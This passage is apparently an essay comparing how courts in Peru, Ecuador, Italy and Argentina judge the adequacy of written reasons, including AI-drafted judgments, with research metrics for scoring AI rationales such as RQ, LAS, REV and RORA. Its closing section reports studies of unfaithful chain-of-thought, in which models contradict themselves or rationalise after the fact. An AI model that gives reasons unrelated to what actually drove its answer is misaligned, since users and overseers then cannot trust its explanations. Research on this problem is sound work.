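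This removes one of the difficulties with Peru's headings. A grader no longer has to choose whether to call an explanation insufficient or incongruent. She could record both, because the incongruence causes the insufficiency.

The court also changed the definition of absent reasons without drawing attention to it. In 2021, reasons were absent if a decision had neither legal nor factual grounds, and insufficient if it had some of each but not enough of one. A decision with facts but no law fitted neither definition. The appendix to the 2021 judgment nevertheless listed such a case as insufficient. It also listed as insufficient a case in which, by the court's own account, the judge had given no reasons for his decision. Under the 2025 version, reasons are absent if either the legal or the factual part is completely missing. If the court could misapply its own definitions, graders with less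 training probably will too.

### What commentators say

Commentators have mostly welcomed the guidelines. Gamboa Pani and Anzieta Reyes (2023), in *Nuevos estándares de motivación planteados por la corte constitucional del Ecuador*, consider them much more useful than the test, but see them as a transformation of it rather than a radical break, because a decision still has to be reasonable, logical and comprehensible. They add that practice will show whether the new approach works. They are right about logic and comprehensibility, which the guidelines keep, with a lower bar, by listing incoherence and incomprehensibility as defects. But the guidelines drop the requirement to apply the law correctly, which was the part of the test the court objected to most.

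Ricaurte approves of the list but concludes that a method for analysing and evaluating arguments matters more than a typology of fallacies. If so, giving graders the names of the defects would help little unless they also learned to identify the question, premises and conclusion in a text.

Gamboa Pani and Anzieta Reyes expect apparent reasons to be among the hardest defects to detect, since they look sufficient. However, the Corte Constitucional del Ecuador, in its 2025 judgment, gave apparent reasons as an example of defects that tend to be clearer to verify than insufficiency in general. Both views can be correct, because a judge starts with a complaint. The party who alleges a defect does not have to name the right category but must say what is wrong and where, so the judge only has to check a passage that someone else has found. Someone grading an AI model's explanation usually has no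 complaint to work from and must find the passage first.

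## Copied, delegated and machine-written reasons in court

Italy's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Court of Cassation, works with a shorter list of defects than the courts of Peru and Ecuador. In April 2014 the Corte di Cassazione, in *Sentenza n.8053 del 07/04/2014* (2014), held that a party can challenge the reasons for a civil judgment only if:

1. there are physically no reasons on the page;
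2. the reasons are merely apparent;
3. they contain statements that nobody could reconcile; or
4. they are objectively incomprehensible.

Reasons that are merely insufficient no longer count as defective. The defect must also be visible in the text of the judgment, without comparison with the case record. Someone grading an AI model's explanation with nothing else to go on is in much the same position as the judges reviewing such a judgment. Assessing reasons from the text alone is harder to defend when the original judge copied the text from someone else or had a chatbot write it.

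### A court that reads only the text

Until 2012 the Italian code of civil procedure allowed an appeal to the Court of Cassation for missing, insufficient or contradictory reasons on a disputed and decisive fact. Under a government decree of June 2012, which became law that August, a party can still complain that the judge overlooked a decisive fact the parties had discussed, but not that the reasons were insufficient. The court read the change as limiting its review of reasons to the "constitutional minimum", which covers only faults so serious that the judgment in effect has no reasons. One argument for the change is that a complaint about insufficient reasons easily turns into a dispute about the evidence, and the court is not supposed to hold a third trial.

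*Il giudizio di cassazione* (Bernardo, Giordano and Romano, 2025), a guide from the court's research office for newly appointed judges, cites an October 2024 decision that still lists the same four defects.

Incongruence is not on the list, and a reader who sees only the judgment would often miss it, because a judge who ignores a claim may never mention it. Italian law therefore treats a failure to rule on a claim as a procedural error, and the court does open the case file to check for such errors. Bernardo and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which appeal judges misread what some injured people were claiming from an insurer and so left one of their claims undecided. Likewise, a grader can find a contradiction by reading only the explanation, but she needs to see what the user asked to find an unanswered question.

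If a lower judge gave no reasons on a point of law but reached the right answer, the court can also supply the reasons itself and let the judgment stand, provided the case needs no further fact-finding. Canada's Supreme Court, by contrast, does not let a good outcome make up for missing justification. A grader should not supply missing reasons, because she would then be grading her own explanation.

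The boundary between insufficient and apparent reasons matters much more under the Italian list than in Peru and Ecuador, where a judge who picks the wrong label does little harm. In Italy the label can decide the appeal, so lawyers have an incentive to describe thin reasons as apparent.

### An expert's figures without the judge's reasoning

Six weeks before the April ruling, the same court decided a case close to that boundary. The law journal La Nuova Procedura Civile published the decision, number 4448/2014, as *Motivazione apparente* (2014). The Naples court of appeal had awarded a man €26,186 for the loss of a testicle. Its judges quoted a court-appointed expert, who had put the disability at 13 to 14 percent. The quoted passage mentioned values from a 2003 ministerial decree and unnamed tables that forensic doctors commonly use. The judges then referred to unspecified tables and stated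 the sum.

The Court of Cassation found that nobody could tell which tables the judges had applied, which percentage they had chosen or how they had arrived at €26,186. The judges had not said that they were adopting the expert's view. The court called the reasons merely apparent, because a reader could not follow how the premises led to the result, and told a different section of the Naples court to decide the amount again. It did the same with a separate award for moral suffering, which the Naples judges had described as part of the physical injury but then compensated separately, citing common experience.

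"Apparent" is used broadly here. A permanent disability of 13 or 14 percent is a real reason for awarding some money, but the judges didn't explain how they got from that percentage to the amount in euros, so a grader could fairly call the explanation insufficient instead. The man's lawyers were evidently unsure about the boundary between the two categories too, since they described two of their other complaints as concerning apparent reasons "or, in the alternative", insufficient and illogical ones.

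The decision is a useful warning about explanations that use numbers. Suppose the bank wrote to the loan applicant that an outside assessor had put her risk of default at 13 to 14 percent and that, according to the usual tables, she could borrow no more than €4,200. The letter would look precise, but she couldn't check the limit without knowing which tables the bank used.

### When a judge may copy

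The most extreme form of borrowing reached the court in a tax case. The tax agency had treated a metal-pressing company as having filed no return for 2000, because the return was on the wrong form, had no valid signature and was not filed electronically. It demanded about €8.3 million in tax, interest and penalties. The regional tax judges upheld the demand, saying that they adopted the agency's arguments and then reproducing its brief without quotation marks. The company had gone bankrupt, and its trustee argued that a copied brief amounts to merely apparent reasons because it shows no independent assessment by the judges.

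The Corte di Cassazione (2015) rejected this argument in ruling 642/2015. A judgment is an act of the state, not a literary work, so the law doesn't require it to be original. The reasons must be clear, unambiguous, complete and attributable to the judge. The court thought it would be hypocritical to make a judge paraphrase a brief that already states the reasons that persuaded him. He also doesn't have to explain why he agrees with those reasons, because good reasons support the decision by themselves, and if every reason needed a further reason, the explanation would never end.

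The court also reviewed its earlier decisions on other kinds of borrowing. Together they give fairly workable conditions:

| Practice | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|
| Adopting an expert's conclusions | The expert's report explains them, and no party has made a specific objection |
| Referring to another document | The judge identifies the document, and the parties know it or can obtain it |
| Copying a party's brief | The reasons are clear and attributable to the judge, and they do not leave out what the other side said against them |
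| Using a pre-printed form | The judge adapts it to the facts of the case |
| Citing precedent | The Court of Cassation has given a consistent answer to the question |

These conditions concern civil and tax judgments. The court expressly left criminal judgments out, because it had examined only the civil code.

The court is right about originality. A test that penalised copying would reward judges for disguising it, and a rubric that did the same would favour a model that rewords its source over one that quotes the relevant sentence. Copying is still a warning sign, because a judge who pastes in one side's brief is more likely to overlook the other side's arguments or produce a text that makes no sense, but the court said that readers should look for those faults directly.

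The court's weaker point is that copying alone does not show that a judge failed to weigh both sides independently, since he may have done so and then used the better-written brief. That is true, but the text gives no evidence that he weighed them. The court assumes he did because he holds a public office, signs the judgment and takes responsibility for its contents.

The assumption has limits, as the court showed by contrasting the tax case with a disciplinary one. A judge had issued two orders for restrictive measures, against nine and eighteen suspects, by copying the prosecutor's requests. The orders still contained phrases such as "this prosecutor", a request to the judge for an arrest, and passages from unrelated cases. The court had upheld the judge's punishment in 2014. It now explained that this judge, unlike the tax judges, had not even tried to make the borrowed text his own.

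### A chatbot's sentence in a conviction

A similar leftover phrase appeared in a criminal judgment in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut. In June 2025 a judge sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for a robbery at a flat. The main evidence was footage from security cameras nearby. A police officer had analysed the footage, and an expert had compared it with photographs of the man and his car. The defence asked the judge to exclude the footage and the expert's report. He refused in point IV of his judgment, and the line just above that point read, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

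Three appeal judges at the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel noticed the line while reviewing the defence's complaints, none of which concerned AI. On 15 October 2025, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), they annulled the conviction on their own initiative and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

Judges could use chatbots under rules that the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had approved that April. The rules, *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), require judges to review whatever the software produces and to protect personal data, and prohibit them from delegating decisions to it. The appeal judges quoted these rules at length.

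The three appeal judges agreed on the result but gave different grounds:

- Carina Estefanía objected that the judge had not disclosed his use of AI or his instructions to it, so nobody could trace his reasoning. She thought he had probably delegated the decision.
- Martín Zacchino found that the judgment lacked reasons. Re-editing a text can be harmless, he wrote, but removing the citations hid the sources, and nobody could tell how much of the text was the judge's.
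- Hernán Dal Verme compared point IV to a "merely dogmatic" answer, meaning a bare assertion, because its origin was unknown. He asked whether the chatbot knew about the defendant's earlier convictions and whether this had biased it.

All three grounds depend on where the text came from. Point IV did contain reasoning. The judge wrote that the defence had failed to show how it was harmed by not seeing the records of how the police extracted the footage, and that experts commonly date a report some days after they begin an examination. A reader applying Ecuador's severing test would delete the chatbot's line and keep all of this reasoning.

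But point IV also had more ordinary faults, and the appeal judges gave them little weight. The judge wrote that the defence had not explained how the difference in dates affected its right to check the expert's work. According to Estefanía's own summary, the defence had repeatedly argued at trial that the change of date prevented it from taking part and from checking which material the expert used. Ignoring that argument plausibly counts as incongruence. Point IV also described the footage as having been played, but Zacchino wrote in a footnote that nobody had played it at the trial. A court could find these two faults only by comparing the judgment with the record.

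### The annulment reversed

On 13 March 2026, five months after the annulment, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut set it aside in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It sent the case to a new panel of appeal judges, who must decide the defence's original complaints, including its objections to the footage and the expert's report. The faults in point IV may therefore still matter.

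The tribunal held that courts review whether the stated reasons are rational, sufficient and congruent. They do not review how a judge arrived at them, because deliberation is secret and a judge need not account for the materials he used. Judges have a professional duty to follow the rules on AI, but breaking them does not automatically void a judgment. Annulment requires substantial damage to a constitutional guarantee or concrete harm to a party, and uncertainty about how the judge wrote his text does not meet either condition.

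A lawyer filed an appeal that still contained fragments of his exchange with an AI system, Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reported in August. A criminal appeals court in Morón, in the province of Buenos Aires, held that using AI is not an independent ground of nullity and that the consequences depend on the quality of the complaints and on whether anyone suffered harm.

The Chubut tribunal's position is consistent, but the tribunal also insisted that human control must be "real, critical and prior" to the judgment, and an appeal court can hardly check this if nobody may examine the deliberation. The leftover line was unusually good evidence that the judge had not read his own text carefully, but the tribunal did not discuss what it implied. In the Italian disciplinary case, similar leftovers counted heavily against the judge, although that case concerned his conduct, not the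 validity of his orders.

### Does someone have to deliberate?

The appeal judges in Esquel drew on an older tradition which holds that only a person can judge. Estefanía quoted the Uruguayan jurist Eduardo Couture, who denied that a judgment is a chain of syllogisms. Couture thought that choosing which law applies and weighing the evidence with knowledge of the world called for a human being with a will. Estefanía also quoted the Italian Piero Calamandrei, who wanted "judges with soul". Both men were attacking the idea that human judges apply the law mechanically, not writing about generative AI, so their arguments support a rule about software only indirectly.

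José Ignacio Pastore and Nicolás Stegmayer, whose 2025 article Dal Verme quoted, argue that judges must not delegate decisions such as sentencing to AI, and that any use of AI must be traceable and recorded in the case file. A defendant should be able to question everything that influenced the decision, including an algorithm's suggestion. Disclosure would have met some of the objections in Esquel, because the parties could have read the judge's instructions to the AI and seen whether he had asked it to improve his prose or to supply an answer.

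The Chubut tribunal replied, in effect, that judges have always used aids. It grouped AI with legal literature, precedents and academic exchanges, none of which a judge has to document. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a chatbot can write a finished answer to this defendant's objection in seconds, and a textbook does not contain one.

There is a good practical argument for judging the text alone, since nobody can inspect a judge's mind. A human judge can also sign a clerk's draft unread, or decide by instinct and find reasons afterwards. The Corte di Cassazione concluded in the tax case that readers should assess a judgment objectively, whatever psychological path its author followed. Clear machine-written reasons give a defendant more to attack on appeal than a confused page the judge wrote himself.

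Some failures, however, cannot be detected from the text alone. In Colombia, the defence in a trial for sexual offences found a draft conviction in the digital case file before the oral hearings had ended. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that the draft showed signs of AI, assessed the evidence and imposed 18 years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial. However well reasoned the draft was, its author could not have considered closing arguments that nobody had yet made. Invented sources can be just as hard to detect. Estefanía mentioned a US federal judge who had to replace a ruling because it cited precedents that did not exist, which a reader would discover only by looking them up.

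Zacchino quoted a passage from the Argentine jurist Fernando Díaz Cantón that helps explain the disagreement. Díaz Cantón holds that reasons a judge never wrote down do not count, however good they were. He adds that having to write reasons down changes how the judge thinks, because the judge must reason from the start in a way he can later defend in public. The first point favours judging the text, while the second explains why it matters who produced it. If a chatbot writes the reasons and the judge only signs them, the defendant may still get a text he can challenge, but the judge never had to test the decision by explaining it.

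Generated text can therefore satisfy part of the duty. A judge who checks a generated draft against the file, corrects it and adopts it may also have deliberated properly, but the draft's fluency is not evidence that he did. The Corte di Cassazione observed that people increasingly treat a judgment's reasons as proof of how much work the judge did and how well he did it. That inference was never very reliable, and it is much weaker when a detailed page takes little effort to produce.

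The Italian condition that reasons be attributable to the judge is harder to apply when an AI model makes the decision as well as writing the explanation. The bank that uses the model can take responsibility for the explanation by signing it, which the model cannot do. If the bank adopts the figure of 52 percent as its ground for refusing the loan, the applicant can hold it to that figure and demand a new decision once she proves that the correct figure is 35 percent. But if the model had actually refused her because of her postcode, running the same model again would produce another refusal.

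## Rationales that only restate the answer

A commonsense quiz for AI models includes a question about where to keep personal mushrooms fresh, and the answer is "refrigerator". Chen and colleagues pair this answer with the rationale "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The rationale is true and relevant, but it adds nothing to the answer. The researchers note that language models often produce such vacuous rationales.

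Of the things computer scientists have measured, vacuous rationales are the closest to merely apparent reasons. The bank's bare refusal is also a vacuous rationale. Several research groups have tried to make computers recognise such rationales, and it has proved surprisingly difficult.

### Why older metrics reward restatement

Two metrics from 2020 score a rationale on simulatability, which is how much it helps a reader predict the answer. A small language model, called the simulator, acts as the reader.

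The simpler metric is rationale quality (RQ), which Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, define as a difference between two accuracies:

RQ = accuracy with question and rationale − accuracy with question alone

Accuracy here means how often the simulator gives the correct answer, regardless of the original model's answer. Suppose the simulator, given only the mushroom question, answers "cellar". With the vacuous rationale it switches to "refrigerator", because the rationale contains that word. The gain on this question is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible. A rationale about cold slowing decay could not score higher, and it would score lower if the simulator did not infer "refrigerator" from it.

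Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, saw this problem and tried to control for it. Their metric, LAS, asks the simulator to predict the model's own answer rather than the correct one. It also sorts the rationales into two groups. A rationale leaks if the simulator can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. The gain for a single rationale is 1 if the simulator is right only with it, −1 if the simulator is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. Then:

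LAS₁ = average gain over the leaking rationales

LAS₀ = average gain over the non-leaking rationales

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) ÷ 2

The researchers did not regard leakage as a fault. They estimated that human explanations leak the answer about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another. Courts would presumably agree, since a judge does nothing wrong by stating the conclusion along with the reasons.

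Weighting the two groups equally stops leaking rationales from dominating the score, but they can still raise it by giving the answer away. In a hypothetical set of 100 rationales, 90 leak. On those 90 questions, the simulator is right 60 times without the rationale and 87 times with it, so LAS₁ is 27 ÷ 90, or 0.30. The other ten rationales don't change the simulator's accuracy, so LAS₀ is 0. The final score is the average of the two, 0.15, even if all 90 leaking rationales only restate the answer. If all 100 leaked, there would be no rationales from which to calculate LAS₀, so the final score would be undefined.

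Chen and colleagues found that the metrics LAS and RQ gave high scores to vacuous rationales in a test on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with human-written explanations.

The two metrics can also undervalue good explanations. If the simulator can already answer the question without the rationale, even an excellent rationale adds nothing to its accuracy, so a score of zero can mean either that the rationale is useless or that the question was easy. When Chen and colleagues scored 250 high-quality explanations written by the language model GPT-3, LAS was zero for 56 percent of them and RQ was zero for 60 percent.

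### Subtracting the restatement

Chen and colleagues' REV metric compares a rationale with a vacuous one instead of with no rationale.

1. Build the baseline, b. A language model merges the question and the answer into one statement, such as the sentence about mushrooms. Where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, a template joins the two with "implies", "contradicts" or "is not related to". Another model then paraphrases the result, so that the evaluators cannot simply learn the template.
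2. Train two evaluators to produce the answer. Both start from the same language model, T5 Large. One of them, g′, reads only b. The other, g, reads b together with a rationale r written by a person.
3. Score a new rationale by comparing the probabilities that the two evaluators give to the answer y:

REV(x, y, r) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

The question x enters only through b. The score for a whole dataset is the average over its examples.

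Although b contains the answer, g′ could be unsure what it is, because g′ receives neither the question nor the options. It has to infer which words in the sentence were the answer, and these might be "refrigerator", "mushrooms" or "fresh".

Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.50. The table shows three possible rationales, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Rationale | Probability from g | REV |
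|---|---|---|
| Cold slows the growth of the mould that spoils food. | 0.90 | log 0.90 − log 0.50 = 0.59 |
| Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. | 0.50 | log 0.50 − log 0.50 = 0 |
| Mushrooms grow in damp woodland. | 0.20 | log 0.20 − log 0.50 = −0.92 |

A positive score means the rationale adds information that supports the answer. A score of zero means it adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means it makes the answer less likely.

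To compare REV with human opinion, Chen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge four kinds of rationale for 230 ECQA questions. The workers ranked them in this order:

1. rationales written by people;
2. those of a model that knew the correct answer;
3. those of a model that answered first and then explained;
4. those of a model that explained first and then answered.

REV produced the same order, with average scores of 0.79, 0.78, 0.58 and 0.56. LAS and RQ reversed the last two. But the workers did not rate the constructed vacuous baselines, and their instructions said that combining the question and the answer counts as no additional information. The study is therefore good evidence about how REV ranks ordinary rationales, but the researchers assumed from the start that restatement is worthless.

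REV also scores some individual rationales wrongly. One question asks what friends might do plenty of when they get together to watch a film, and the answer is "have fun". A model repeated the question as a statement ending "you might do plenty of fun". REV gave this rationale 1.47, more than three times the average for that model's rationales in the same dataset. Perhaps the repetition led g to assign the answer a higher probability.

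Another question asks where to put a car near a house. The human explanation of the answer, "driveway", scored 0.48, and the absurd sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43. Sentences like this usually scored much lower than the human explanations of the same answers, averaging 0.26 against 1.14.

### RORA's objection and remedy

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that REV's baseline, b, can leak the answer. If g′ can infer the answer from b, a rationale can add little. Suppose g′ gives the answer a probability of 0.98. A perfect rationale would raise this to 1, but its REV score would be only 0.02. This can easily happen with yes-or-no questions. For example, if b states that Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the answer must be "yes".

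Jiang and colleagues also object that REV's evaluators are not given the question, which people judging a rationale have normally read. Repeating the question therefore counts as new information and scored 0.436 in their test.

Their own three-stage metric, RORA, goes back to comparing the rationale with the question alone, but it trains the evaluator to ignore words that give the answer away.

1. Find the giveaway words. A very simple model learns to guess the answer from the rationale without the question. It is too simple to follow an argument, so it relies on words such as "True". The method flags the words that most influence its guesses across the whole dataset.
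2. Rewrite them. A second model fills in the flagged places once for each possible answer. One copy of a rationale may then end "The answer is True" and another "The answer is False", while the correct answer on record stays the same.
3. Train the evaluator on all the copies, with a penalty that pushes it to rely only on what predicts the answer equally well in every version. The flagged words no longer help, so it has to use the rest of the text.

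The score is the average of log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x), where p is the trained evaluator and p₀ is a model that receives only the question.

Deleting the flagged words would be simpler, but a gap can also hint at the missing word. In "he does ___ ride horses", that word is almost certainly "not".

RORA resembles the severing test that Ecuador's constitutional court uses, except that the words it discounts are those that only announce the result.

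Jiang and colleagues tried the metrics on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. For the question about Chuck Norris, the human-written rationale states that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. The researchers compared such facts with three artificial alternatives:

| Metric | Facts | Facts plus the answer | Restatement (vacuous) | Answer alone |
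|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

The metrics use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row. LAS gives the restatement more than five times the score of the facts, and RQ nearly three times. REV's designers built it to catch restatement, but it scores the bare answer highest and the facts lowest. Only RORA scores the facts well above the restatement. Adding the answer to the facts barely changes RORA's score, which is consistent with the Peruvian ruling that superfluous reasons are not a defect.

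RORA's score for a vacuous rationale, 0.043, is still above zero, and the scores depend on which language model is the evaluator. With a different model, the facts scored 0.381 and the restatement 0.026. REV did much better on ECQA, where the answers are words or phrases rather than true or false. It gave the human rationales 0.284 and the vacuous ones 0.013, so the objection to its baseline matters more for some tasks than for others.

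The researchers also asked people to rate rationales that four language models wrote for 229 StrategyQA questions. The scale ran from −1, for an explanation that does not justify the answer, to 3, for one with sufficient additional information.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Flan-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| RORA | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
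| RQ | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| LAS | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 |

RORA and RQ both rank the four models in the same order as people do, but RQ failed badly on the restatements. A metric's agreement with people about ordinary rationales is therefore weak evidence that it can detect ones that only restate the answer.

Under RORA, GPT-4's rationales also score well above the human-written facts. One likely reason is that the human lists give the essential facts but not the steps from them to the answer. The Naples judges similarly did not explain how they got from the percentage of disability to the award.

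For individual rationales, RORA's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. RORA's correlation may be high enough to compare models over hundreds of questions, but it is far too weak to decide whether one applicant's letter contains a reason, as a court must.

### How far the metrics match the law

The metrics and the courts' tests both concern what the text adds to the bare decision. The closest match to the legal categories is the questionnaire that both research teams gave their human raters. Raters first judged whether the explanation justified the answer. If it did, they rated how much it added beyond repeating the question and answer, from no additional information to enough.

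An explanation that fails the first question might contain irrelevant reasons. One that passes but adds nothing corresponds to merely apparent reasons, and one that adds only a little may be insufficient. This order of questions is practical, though a lawyer would object that a restatement doesn't justify anything. It also helps with the two graders' disagreement over the bare loan refusal. If saying that the applicant failed the criteria only repeats that the bank said no, the letter adds nothing, and both graders should mark it as merely apparent. Graders still have to judge whether an explanation adds nothing or a little.

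The automatic scores are further from the law, mainly because helping someone predict a decision is different from justifying it. A letter that begins "We are sorry to tell you" predicts a refusal very well but gives no reason for it. RORA might learn to ignore "sorry", but other cues are harder to find. The opposite problem arises when the outcome is obvious without the letter. If the file shows debt payments of 52 percent and the bank's limit is 40, a good simulator can already predict the refusal, so the explanation gains little or nothing under LAS or RQ, although the applicant needs it just as much.

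The metrics also differ in how they handle wrong answers. Calculating RQ requires the correct answer, which is unknown for many decisions. For example, a bank that refuses a loan will never learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. LAS and REV require only the model's answer, but they can give a high score to a rationale that supports a wrong answer well. Chen and colleagues applied REV to step-by-step reasoning from GPT-3 and LaMDA, an older Google model. LaMDA answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-3 (59 versus 77 percent) but had a higher average REV score (0.99 versus 0.92).

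A court that requires only sufficient reasons can accept this, but RQ is harder to reconcile with that standard. When a model clearly explains a wrong answer, the rationale leads the simulator away from the correct answer and loses points. In tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues, human rationales raised accuracy by 8 to 21 percentage points, while rationales from models that produced the answer and the explanation together lowered it by 1 to 6. RQ thus mixes correctness with sufficiency, the mistake Ecuador's court found in its own 2012 test.

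Training an evaluator is another practical obstacle. For ECQA, the REV team had about 7,600 training questions with fairly good human rationales. A bank would need a comparable collection of well-explained loan decisions, and its existing letters might be too poor to learn from. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV depends on the quality of these examples, which varies a lot. For example, in another dataset, CoS-E, the human rationale for the question about friends and films is "when the working day is done".

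### Empty explanations from newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. More recent work mostly does not use a specially trained evaluator, and some of it avoids the leakage problem by changing the task.

The simulatability gain that Mayne and colleagues measured on models such as GPT-5.2 is one example. Their predictor already has the model's first answer when it predicts the second, so repeating the first answer should not help. Without an explanation, the five predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With an explanation, they did so in 12 to 20 percent. However, a confident restatement might also make them less likely to predict a change, and so increase the gain through emphasis alone. Replacing the real explanations with vacuous ones would show how large this effect is.

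A more basic worry is that the simulator may not use the explanation at all. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a classifier would label texts, including short biographies labelled by occupation. The models seemed to rely mostly on their own knowledge of the task. For the class "dentist", one explanation method gave words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Professor" and "Faculty" as signs that a person was not a dentist. Both methods got the same average score on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

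Researchers can hide the class names behind labels such as Class_0 to force the simulators to use the explanations. Poché and colleagues did this and tested a baseline that explains each prediction by naming the predicted class, so the explanation for "surgeon" is "surgeon". Like the mushroom sentence, this explanation only restates the answer. The baseline still beat every other concept-based method they tested, because it told the simulator what the hidden label meant. They sensibly recommend including such a baseline in any test with hidden labels. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones may behave differently.

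*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gives the example of a model whose entire reasoning is "the answer is 5". The usual measures of efficiency rate this reasoning highly because it is short and contains no repetition or changes of direction. The researchers instead gave a weaker model increasingly long portions of a model's reasoning and recorded whether it reached the correct answer. They tested 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models this way.

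The weaker model's average accuracy can't distinguish the empty example from useful reasoning, because the weaker model can copy the 5. A second score therefore measures how evenly the weaker model's first correct answers are spread through the reasoning, and it is low if everything useful arrives at once. The researchers also repeated the first measurement using only the portions in which the answer had not yet appeared. The ranking of the 12 models stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh in how much its reasoning helped the weaker models. Its reasoning had content but may have skipped steps that a weaker model needs, which is closer to insufficient reasons.

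Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, use a similar calculation for the opposite purpose. They study reasoning that a model writes when it can already see the answer, a common way of making training data. One of their measures is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the reasoning removes:

probabilistic anchoring = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] ÷ [−ℓ(A | Q)]

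Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer A given the question Q, with or without the reasoning R. Peng and colleagues limit the result to between 0 and 1. The numerator is similar to the gain that raises scores on older metrics. They expect valid reasoning to make the answer more predictable, but they treat a very high value as a sign that the text encodes the answer instead of deriving it.

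They also told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Its reasoning then shared fewer words with the answer, but by another measure the answer influenced each step more strongly. A metric based only on shared words would have given this reasoning a better score for hiding the answer's influence.

Other researchers ask a language model to judge whether an explanation is empty, which is closer to using a rubric. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a study of misinformation, a large Qwen3 model scores each rationale from 1 to 5 on how much new knowledge it adds to the claim it assesses. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) treats steps that restate the question, by repeating information from the programming task, as one category of redundancy.

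The rule in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) most resembles a legal one. It applies to AI judges that compare two answers and explain their choice. A rationale passes if it identifies a specific strength of the better answer or a specific fault in the other, such as a factual error. It fails if it only asserts that one answer is better, more accurate or more complete, or if it mentions only superficial features such as formatting. The evaluation covers only rationales for correct verdicts, so a rationale for a wrong verdict earns no credit.

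A language model can apply such a rule to some extent. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) replaced some specific explanations with generic ones, and an AI judge then accepted fewer of them as useful. This is a good test because the researchers know which explanations they made generic, but openly generic wording is the easiest kind to catch. Suppose the bank wrote, "We refused your application after assessing fourteen indicators, including your income, your existing debts and your employment history." The letter sounds specific, but the applicant still does not know which indicator counted against her.

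## Explanations that contradict themselves or answer another question

An explanation can contain many specific facts and still fail because the facts conflict or answer the wrong question. Courts call reasons "contradictory" when they conflict and "incongruent" when they miss or distort the question. Computer scientists have studied contradiction in some detail, although part of what they measure has no legal counterpart. They have studied incongruence much less.

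### The same answer to opposite questions

Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether India's Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. By its earlier reasoning the answer should be yes, but the model again answered no, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

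Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, generated 4,834 such pairs about places, books, films and people. One question in each pair has the answer yes and the other has the answer no, so giving the same answer to both is a contradiction. The models had to reason step by step before answering, and they answered each question ten times. The researchers flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

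1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all the questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
3. The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

Requiring a lean helps exclude pairs on which the model was merely unlucky. In a larger run of 200 attempts per question, Gemini answered "no" 198 times about the river and 126 times about the salt flat. Its accuracy was 99 percent on the river question and at most 37 percent on the salt flat question.

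The table shows the share of pairs that the researchers flagged for each model.

| Model | Flagged (%) | Model | Flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.25 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 0.25 |
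| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 0.04 |

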